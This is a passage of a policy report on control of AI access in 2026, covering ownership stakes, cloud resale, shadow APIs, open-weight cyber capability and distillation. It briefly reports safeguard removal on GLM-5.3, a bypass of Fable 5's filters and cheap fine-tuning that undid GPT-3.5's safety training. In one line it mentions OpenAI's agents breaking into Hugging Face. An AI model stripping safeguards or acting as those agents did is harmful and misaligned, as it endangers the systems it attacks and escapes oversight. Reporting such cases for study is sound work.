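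Microsoft used to have much more power over OpenAI. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total, and the early deal made it the only outside company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses. OpenAI also had to run everything on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes how the arrangement became strained once OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide. In October 2025 the two companies agreed on a restructuring that left the OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI's original non-profit, with 26% of the business and Microsoft with about 27%.

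Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in that deal, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By the end of September 2026, Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24%. Microsoft did not explain the fall, though a stake shrinks whenever a company issues new shares to others. Of the two large shareholders, only the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026).

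| Developer | Holder | Stake | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7% | None |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7% | None |
| Anthropic | Founder LLC | One share with no economic rights | Majority of votes for the minority of seats |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share with no economic rights | Elects and removes the majority |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% (October 2025) | Appoints the board |
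| OpenAI | Microsoft | 24% (September 2026) | Does not appoint the board |

Microsoft's business ties to OpenAI are much stronger than its voting rights. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September, almost 11% of its sales. Some of this was payment for cloud services and some was a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, which OpenAI must pay until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions. That debt probably gives Microsoft little leverage, because OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the time, according to the investor site article *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). The article also cites an estimate that OpenAI would spend about $45 billion more than it earned in 2026. OpenAI cannot easily do without large cloud suppliers, but Microsoft would also lose a lot of revenue if it stopped serving OpenAI.

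Anthropic depends on its suppliers in a similar way. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Amazon and Google could hurt Anthropic badly by withdrawing their cloud services, but they would also damage an investment worth about 4% to 5% of their own market value. Their shares give them no vote on whom Anthropic serves.

### Selling closed models through a cloud

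Customers can get Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, the part of Microsoft's cloud that sells AI models. Many large organisations prefer to buy through a cloud company because they already have a contract, billing and security rules set up with it. For example, a hospital that keeps its patient records on Amazon's cloud can add a model without sending data to a new supplier.

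On Bedrock, AWS hosts the models and checks and suspends customers, while Anthropic decides which models AWS may offer. Anthropic cannot easily single out a misbehaving customer because, by default, it does not see customers' requests. However, Anthropic must approve the users of its least restricted models.

A developer needs the cooperation of the cloud companies that host its model to withdraw it from everyone. When the June export order arrived, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on its own platforms that evening, but it would have needed AWS to act on the copies in AWS's accounts, which Anthropic cannot enter. The same division affected the model's return in July, when Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms before it came back on the clouds. Although Commerce had lifted its controls for every route at once, a hospital that bought the model through its cloud provider had to wait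 longer than one with an Anthropic account. Some of the delay may have been technical, because the returned model came with a new filter.

Keeping both kinds of account would have spared the second hospital that wait, but it would not have helped in June, when the order closed every route. It protects better against a decision by one cloud company, provided that another sells the same model. While Microsoft had exclusive rights, customers could get OpenAI's models only through Azure or directly from OpenAI. An April 2026 agreement allows OpenAI to work with other cloud providers.

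Amazon's influence in the Fable 5 affair also had little to do with its shares in Anthropic. Amazon had no vote on whether Anthropic should sell the model. Its researchers found the bypass that led to the government's order, but any company with skilled testers and an account could have done the same.

### OpenAI threatens to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets software developers choose between AI models from several companies. In mid-August Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

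OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. As evidence, it said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its next model.

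Neither example involved Cursor, whose team OpenAI praised after nearly four years of working together. OpenAI still had grounds for concern, because a new owner can change how a company uses the answers it receives, including whether it trains a competing model on them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its best models out of a rival's product. And Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, though a jury found that he had sued too late. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered.

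Cursor's users got 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed and far more than the 90 minutes or so Anthropic had in June. They could also switch to other companies' models without leaving Cursor. But the decision affected them well before the deadline, because OpenAI said at once that it would not supply future models to Cursor and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. A programmer who wanted the newest OpenAI model would have had to find it elsewhere.

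OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies announced a new agreement. Grok Build will offer the GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. Neither company has published those protections or the price.

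OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may want more revenue before it lists its shares. SpaceX may want to protect the value of a product it has just paid $60 billion for, and may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX still owned the tool in December, so either better contract terms were enough to satisfy OpenAI, or OpenAI's distrust of Musk's companies was never the whole reason. Perhaps SpaceX would have refused such terms without the threat.

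Whatever the motive, software developers who had broken no rule nearly lost a supplier because someone bought the company between them and that supplier. A hospital that gets a model through a small security firm runs the same risk if a rival of the model's developer buys the firm. The hospital probably won't know whether the firm's contract with the developer has a change-of-owner clause, because such contracts are private.

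### Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website from which people download open-weight models. In September Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. At the time of the announcement, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site and had shared at least three million models on it, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

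Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted by Reuters in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials also asked about Nvidia's other acquisitions, its investments and whether it had put pressure on customers. The wider investigation began under President Biden. The department often asks companies about proposed mergers, so its questions do not mean that it will try to block this one.

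Nvidia's power would differ from the power OpenAI had over Cursor, because if Nvidia took a model off the site, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, and another site could offer it if the licence allowed. The more realistic worry is that Nvidia would favour its own products, for example by making models easier to run on its chips than on those of AMD or Google. Most visitors would still find the models they wanted, but rival chipmakers could lose customers. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would own the main source of open alternatives to the closed models from which it profits.

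Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly promised that the site will stay open to models, clouds and computing platforms from across the industry, and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia, the buyer, could later abandon this promise, but the department could try to make it an enforceable condition of the sale. Officials can compare the deal with Nvidia's purchase in December 2025 of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists feared losing access, and Nvidia made them a similar promise.

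There are also good arguments for the deal. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has an interest in keeping open-weight models plentiful and easy to find. It can also afford to host millions of files. The risk is greatest for users who need a model that competes with an Nvidia product, or who want to run models on another company's hardware.

### Shadow APIs

Some resellers have no agreement with the developer. OpenAI does not offer direct use of its API in China, Russia or Iran, and prices and payment rules keep out other customers, so a market of unofficial sellers has grown to serve them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and defines them as services that sell indirect access to closed models, get around the developer's regional limits, and do not reveal where they send customers' requests. The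 definition excludes cloud services such as Azure and open intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which publish their sources.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the services in academic papers, because researchers often publish the code behind their experiments. They started with 2,113 papers that had published code and been accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API at least once. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, found more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

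Individuals who gave no clear information about who they were ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven used free software, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, that can combine several developers' models behind one address and pass on access to other people. A person with modest technical skill could set up such a business. Four of the services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper, leaving their customers with no obvious company to complain to.

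The team also checked whether buyers got the model they paid for. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular shadow services, averaged three runs per test, and compared the results with those from the developer's own API. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow services.

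A badly run service could also produce different answers, so these alone do not prove that a seller swapped the model. The team therefore used fingerprinting, which involves sending carefully chosen questions to a model and comparing its replies with those of known models. The fingerprint did not match in 11 of the 24 cases, and in three more the replies were noticeably far from the official model's. Fingerprinting gives probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of a swap, not proof. They do not claim to know what the sellers intended, and they do not extend the results to the 14 services they did not test.

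The count of 17 is probably too low, because the search could find only services whose addresses appeared in public code. It would have missed those used mainly by companies, hobbyists or criminals, so the count is weak evidence of how common shadow APIs are outside research.

These resellers make it harder for developers to control who uses dual-use capabilities. If a shadow service does pass requests on to the real model, the developer sees the reseller's account, not the person making the request. Closing that account cuts off honest and dishonest customers together, and the reseller may open another. Shadow services can also distort safety tests. On the three services, scores for harmful answers ranged from 0.23 points below the official model's to almost double, so a researcher could conclude that a model was much safer or more dangerous than it is. Someone who pasted a hospital's private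 code into such a service would give it to an anonymous operator, and might get back an analysis from a weaker model.

Zhang and colleagues tested general models from before spring 2026, so their audit does not show whether anyone can buy the restricted cyber models this way. OpenAI requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved network addresses, which should make resale harder. The ordinary models are easier to resell and can still review code for flaws.

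### Many hosts for the same open-weight model

Companies may also openly host open-weight models for others, because they can download the weights themselves. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied how such hosts differ. They work on AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and directs requests to them, and they used its data from October to December 2025. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model and 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, which the study groups together.

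A customer whom one host turns away can therefore usually go to another, but the replacement may not do the same job. Li and colleagues found that prices stayed fairly close to the developer's own, while hosts varied more in speed, how clearly they reported errors and which types of request they accepted. Hosts also differed in context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once. An engineer who wants the model to look for flaws across many files of a program may find a host with a short limit useless, even if it is cheap and fast.

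Switching between hosts can also save money and time. In one comparison, sending each request to a suitable host cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by 37.8%. In another, it made DeepSeek-V3.2 generate text about 90% faster on average than when bought directly from the developer. Li and colleagues have an interest in these results because AI Ping provides this kind of switching. They also did not check that the answers were equally good, or that every host ran exactly the released weights. Some hosts may compress a model to save memory, which can make its answers worse. The audit of shadow APIs gives some idea of how much the model a customer receives can differ from the one named.

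The number of hosts is also a poor guide to whether a particular customer can find what it needs. Basic versions of Alibaba's Qwen models were more widely available than versions trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step, although applications often need the latter. Customers also kept using old versions after better ones came out. Li and colleagues suggest that a company has good reason to keep using a version it has already tested and adjusted its software to.

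A hospital may spend months checking one version of an open-weight model that it uses through a hosting company. If the host stops offering that version, other hosts may still have it, and the hospital can download the weights as a last resort. It would still need to test the new host's service before trusting it with patient records, because the published weights determine only part of what the service does.

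## Open-weight models and distillation: when users get a copy

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over every copy. Developers of closed models face a related problem, because customers can use a model's answers to train their own models. How much either practice weakens the power to refuse access depends largely on how far the models people can own trail the best closed ones. Most estimates from 2026 put this gap at two to seven months.

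### What a developer gives up by publishing

Closed developers' main defences against misuse, such as filtering requests and closing accounts, do not work on a model that runs on the user's own machine. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the loss of these defences permanent. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone can copy the model's files, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

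A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can undo that training. Anthropic tested this on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but answered after a few repeated attempts.

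Developers and governments still have some influence after publication. A developer can attach a licence that restricts use, and Epoch AI's list of models separates open weights with such restrictions from those anyone may use. The Beijing company Moonshot AI, for example, restricted the use of its Kimi K2 but not of the later K2.6. A cloud company has a reason to comply with a licence because it risks a lawsuit, but a criminal group running the model in secret has no such reason.

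A site such as Hugging Face can make a model harder to find by removing it. Computing power also limits who can use the largest models, and a US rule of November 2026 restricts how much of it Chinese companies can rent abroad. Computing power becomes less of a limit as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year or less.

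The developer's strongest remaining power is to keep the next model closed. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but it offers the large Qwen 4 only through an API, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Google published Gemma 4 in April and had released no successor by late November. Users can keep the earlier models, but they cannot make either company publish an improved one.

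### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest date on which a closed model did equally well, and count the months from that date to the open-weight model's release.

AISI used this approach to measure cyber ability in July 2026. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released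 almost seven months earlier.

From these results AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave less weight to the network tests because it had few of them. On the network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best cyber model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months. AISI warned that it was not predicting whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

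In August, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, it took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In June, Anthropic had expected this to take other companies six to 12 months, but Z.ai needed less than three.

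Open-weight models still trail the best closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, combined cyber benchmarks into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An April study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, put the lag at about 5.7 months, based on 291 offensive cyber tasks.

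The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI measured it for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average of four months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* had cited Epoch for a lag of six months to a year. Epoch's own earlier figure, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on a different general index, had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days earlier.

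| Published | Measured by | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber tasks | Several | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | Best on each day | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
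| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those estimates. If Epoch had simply required a higher score, the lag would have been six months instead of four.

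The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a figure taken on release day understates how far behind open-weight models usually are.

Other choices push the estimated gap in both directions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and Raschka counts only publicly available ones. A defender approved for Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber may therefore be further ahead of open-weight users than estimated. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly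 underestimated them.

A lag in months also does not show how much better the best closed model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (June 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 took 3.4 months to reach the level of GPT-5.4, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 had by then scored 60. That nine-point gap matters to a bank choosing the model that will find the most flaws, whereas the lag is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs only the ability of last spring's models.

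### Is the gap widening?

In June, some thought the gap between open and closed models might close. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. He did not believe this, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. The gap remained on 3 December, when Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

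By late November the concern had reversed, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, might fall up to nine months behind. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware cited the same Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the nine-point gap in June, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores.

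The nine-month figure is a projection, and Raschka's data do not yet show the gap widening. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The reasons for expecting a wider gap apply to models that Chinese companies have not finished, so the evidence for or against it will come in 2027.

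### Distillation: from access to ownership

Distillation means training a model on a more capable model's answers. A company that does this gets its own model, whose weights it can keep or publish, without stealing the original's weights. The new model may lack some of the original's abilities, but the original's supplier cannot take it away by closing the company's account.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Anthropic blamed Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and OpenAI has accused people linked to Moonshot of the same practice. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation, and told a Chinese newspaper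 in July that the gains came from architectural changes.

The number of exchanges measures the traffic that Anthropic considered suspicious. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic identified that traffic or how much any model learned from it, so the number does not settle the matter. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can both improve its architecture and train on a rival's answers.

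Kimi K3's test results are weak evidence of distillation. The Decoder reports that in tests by AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing office, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Distillation may explain the gap. Closed developers filter out many answers about exploits, so a company that trained on their models' answers would have less material on cyber than on, say, programming. That would also fit the longer lag on cyber tests. But a developer that used no distillation could fall behind on cyber tasks too, for example because it put less effort into them.

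Stronger evidence emerged when closed developers tightened their defences. People familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The new US rule on computing power could delay it to early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a smaller existing model. If the sources are right, American companies can slow a competitor's progress by denying it access to their models, even though the competitor never needed their weights.

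The same report says Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. A single developer cannot stop distillation if a rival sells answers of similar quality with weaker protection. To prevent distillation, every developer with a strong model would have to guard it, and some customers with legitimate reasons for sending many requests would probably come under suspicion.

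### Who publishes open-weight models

The most detailed record of who supplies these models comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analyzes the platform's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The study counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses, many of the study's comparisons count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

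Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then shrank as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators, and Chinese companies' share later grew. Over the whole period, US organisations had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese ones 6.3%. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% and US ones 15.8%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen team 4.6%.

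These shares credit whoever uploaded the file, which hides much of the uploaders' dependence on the original developers. Models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals and international online groups account for well over half of recent downloads. The largest uploader, with 16.4%, was a community around LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage models that larger developers trained. A repackager can make a model usable on cheaper hardware but cannot produce the next generation of models. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing models, many uploaders who look independent in the data would have nothing new to adapt.

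Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a student may download ten models and use none. The data also end in August 2025, before any of the models in the lag estimates for 2026 were released.

Chinese developers still appear to lead among newer open-weight models, though less clearly than before. Raschka ranks Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, as the best American open-weight model. It matched Claude Fable 5, released 177 days before his comparison, which puts the American leader about three months behind the Chinese one. The two countries look closer among smaller models. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scores the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B.

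Users who hold a model's weights also know less about its training data than they used to. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A hospital can run a model without this disclosure for as long as it likes and still be unable to find out what data it was trained on.

### The argument over publishing weights

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer can't replace the copies users already have. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new filter and every customer had it within weeks. Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but attackers would keep the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped for such risks.

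Some attacks do not need the best model, so a six-month lag behind Mythos does not protect against them once an open-weight model is good enough for the task. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. The model did not have to discover the flaws, because the fixes revealed them.

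Defenders use the same models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both have a point, since Hugging Face employs engineers who could put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals do not.

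The case for open weights rests as much on reducing dependence on foreign suppliers as on defence. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have the graphics chips that AI models use. The United States holds about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so they can either run someone else's published weights or send their data to a foreign supplier. The order of June 2026 showed the risk of the second option by cutting off foreign governments and companies that had done nothing wrong.

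Gomes argues that restriction may, paradoxically, reduce safety. If people cannot get a model legally, he expects them to turn to unofficial services, smuggled chips and suppliers outside Western law, where regulators see less. He cites a US case over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. The market in shadow APIs also fits his prediction, because it grew out of regional limits on closed models. But these examples mostly concern chips and closed models, and they show only that some people evade restrictions, not that evasion does more harm than the misuse that restrictions prevent.

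Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, because users can undo safety training in closed models too. He cites a 2024 experiment that did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the company's own customisation service. He is right about closed models, but OpenAI can change or close that service, while a developer cannot change copies of a model that users have already downloaded. He proposes controlling chips instead, using hardware that can prove which workloads it runs and an international overseer comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips already in use lack this function, and he accepts that replacing them would take time, so his proposal could govern future models better than GLM-5.3.

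In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can require a licence from a developer on its territory before publication, and afterwards it can regulate chips, rented computing power and the companies that host the model. It cannot control a copy on a private machine abroad. Controls before publication also have drawbacks. According to an article in Just Security, export controls would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home.

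According to Lawfare, American proposals include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Some of them have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run such models and is buying Hugging Face. A piece published by Tech Policy Press in August opposed a ban but argued that developers of open-weight models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

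The measured lag between open-weight and closed models counts against an American ban on publishing weights. On Raschka's figures, a ban would have removed an American model about six months behind the best closed model but left a Chinese one three months behind. Attackers would have lost nothing, and users who prefer an American supplier would have had to switch. Just Security warns more generally that such a policy would steer the world's open AI towards Chinese models. A ban would make more sense if an American company were about to release an open-weight model with an ability that no other had, because it would delay attackers until another developer matched it.

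The lag is an argument for vetted access only if defenders use the time. AISI's figure of four to seven months is a short time to repair software that thousands of organisations run. By October, patches covered about 7% of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners had counted, and GLM-5.3 had been available since August. Slowing distillation or restricting chips could lengthen the lag, but those measures also affect people who rely on open-weight models for their independence.

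Moonshot's release schedule shows how large that effect could be. The company has published a major model about every six months, and people familiar with it told Reuters that the interval could double if it lost all its overseas computing power. A government that adopted a Kimi model three months behind the best closed one would be about nine months behind when a replacement came out six months later, or 15 months behind if the replacement took a year. Another developer, possibly Amazon, might publish a better model sooner. If none did, the government could still run its copy without anyone's permission, but after a year's wait, attackers with access to newer models would be more than a year ahead.

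## Rented computing power: the US rule of November 2026

Moonshot trains its Kimi models on rented chips and prefers suppliers outside China. Until November 2026, US export controls mostly restricted who could buy advanced chips and where suppliers could send them, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for much of this business, which lets the US government decide who may use machines owned by others in foreign countries.

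### How to train a model on someone else's chips

A data centre operator buys servers with AI chips and rents out time on them. The customer sends its software and training data over the internet, runs the training for weeks or months, and downloads the finished weights. The weights can therefore end up in Beijing even if the chips never leave Malaysia. The operator can stop the training by closing the customer's account, but afterwards it can restrict the model's use only if the customer also rents chips from it to run the model.

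US chip controls applied to shipments. In late 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended them to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so Chinese companies could no longer simply buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented the chips. BIS had also advised that supplying computing power fell outside its regulations. Critics of the June order on Fable 5 applied the same reasoning to hosted models.

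Data centres serving Chinese customers then multiplied in South-east Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. The investment bank Natixis cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. About two-thirds of that is in South-east Asia, or roughly 15% of China's total.

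### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, rented computing power in Malaysia to Alibaba, according to *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* in The Business Times. The rental seemed lawful under the way BIS enforced its rules at the time. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal.

The investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Raj in *Explained*. The government did not act against Megaspeed itself until 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed and six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists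 Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will presume that licence applications should be denied. The listing blocks new supplies but does not take away chips Megaspeed already has.

The case became a political scandal in mid-November, after news of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. China calls the spying accusations groundless. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US and Singaporean investigations are still open.

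BIS released the rule on 15 November, a few days after Huang's resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. The law firm WilmerHale reads this credit as a sign of disagreement within the government.

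### What the rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two main licence requirements, one based on who uses the chips and the other on where they go.

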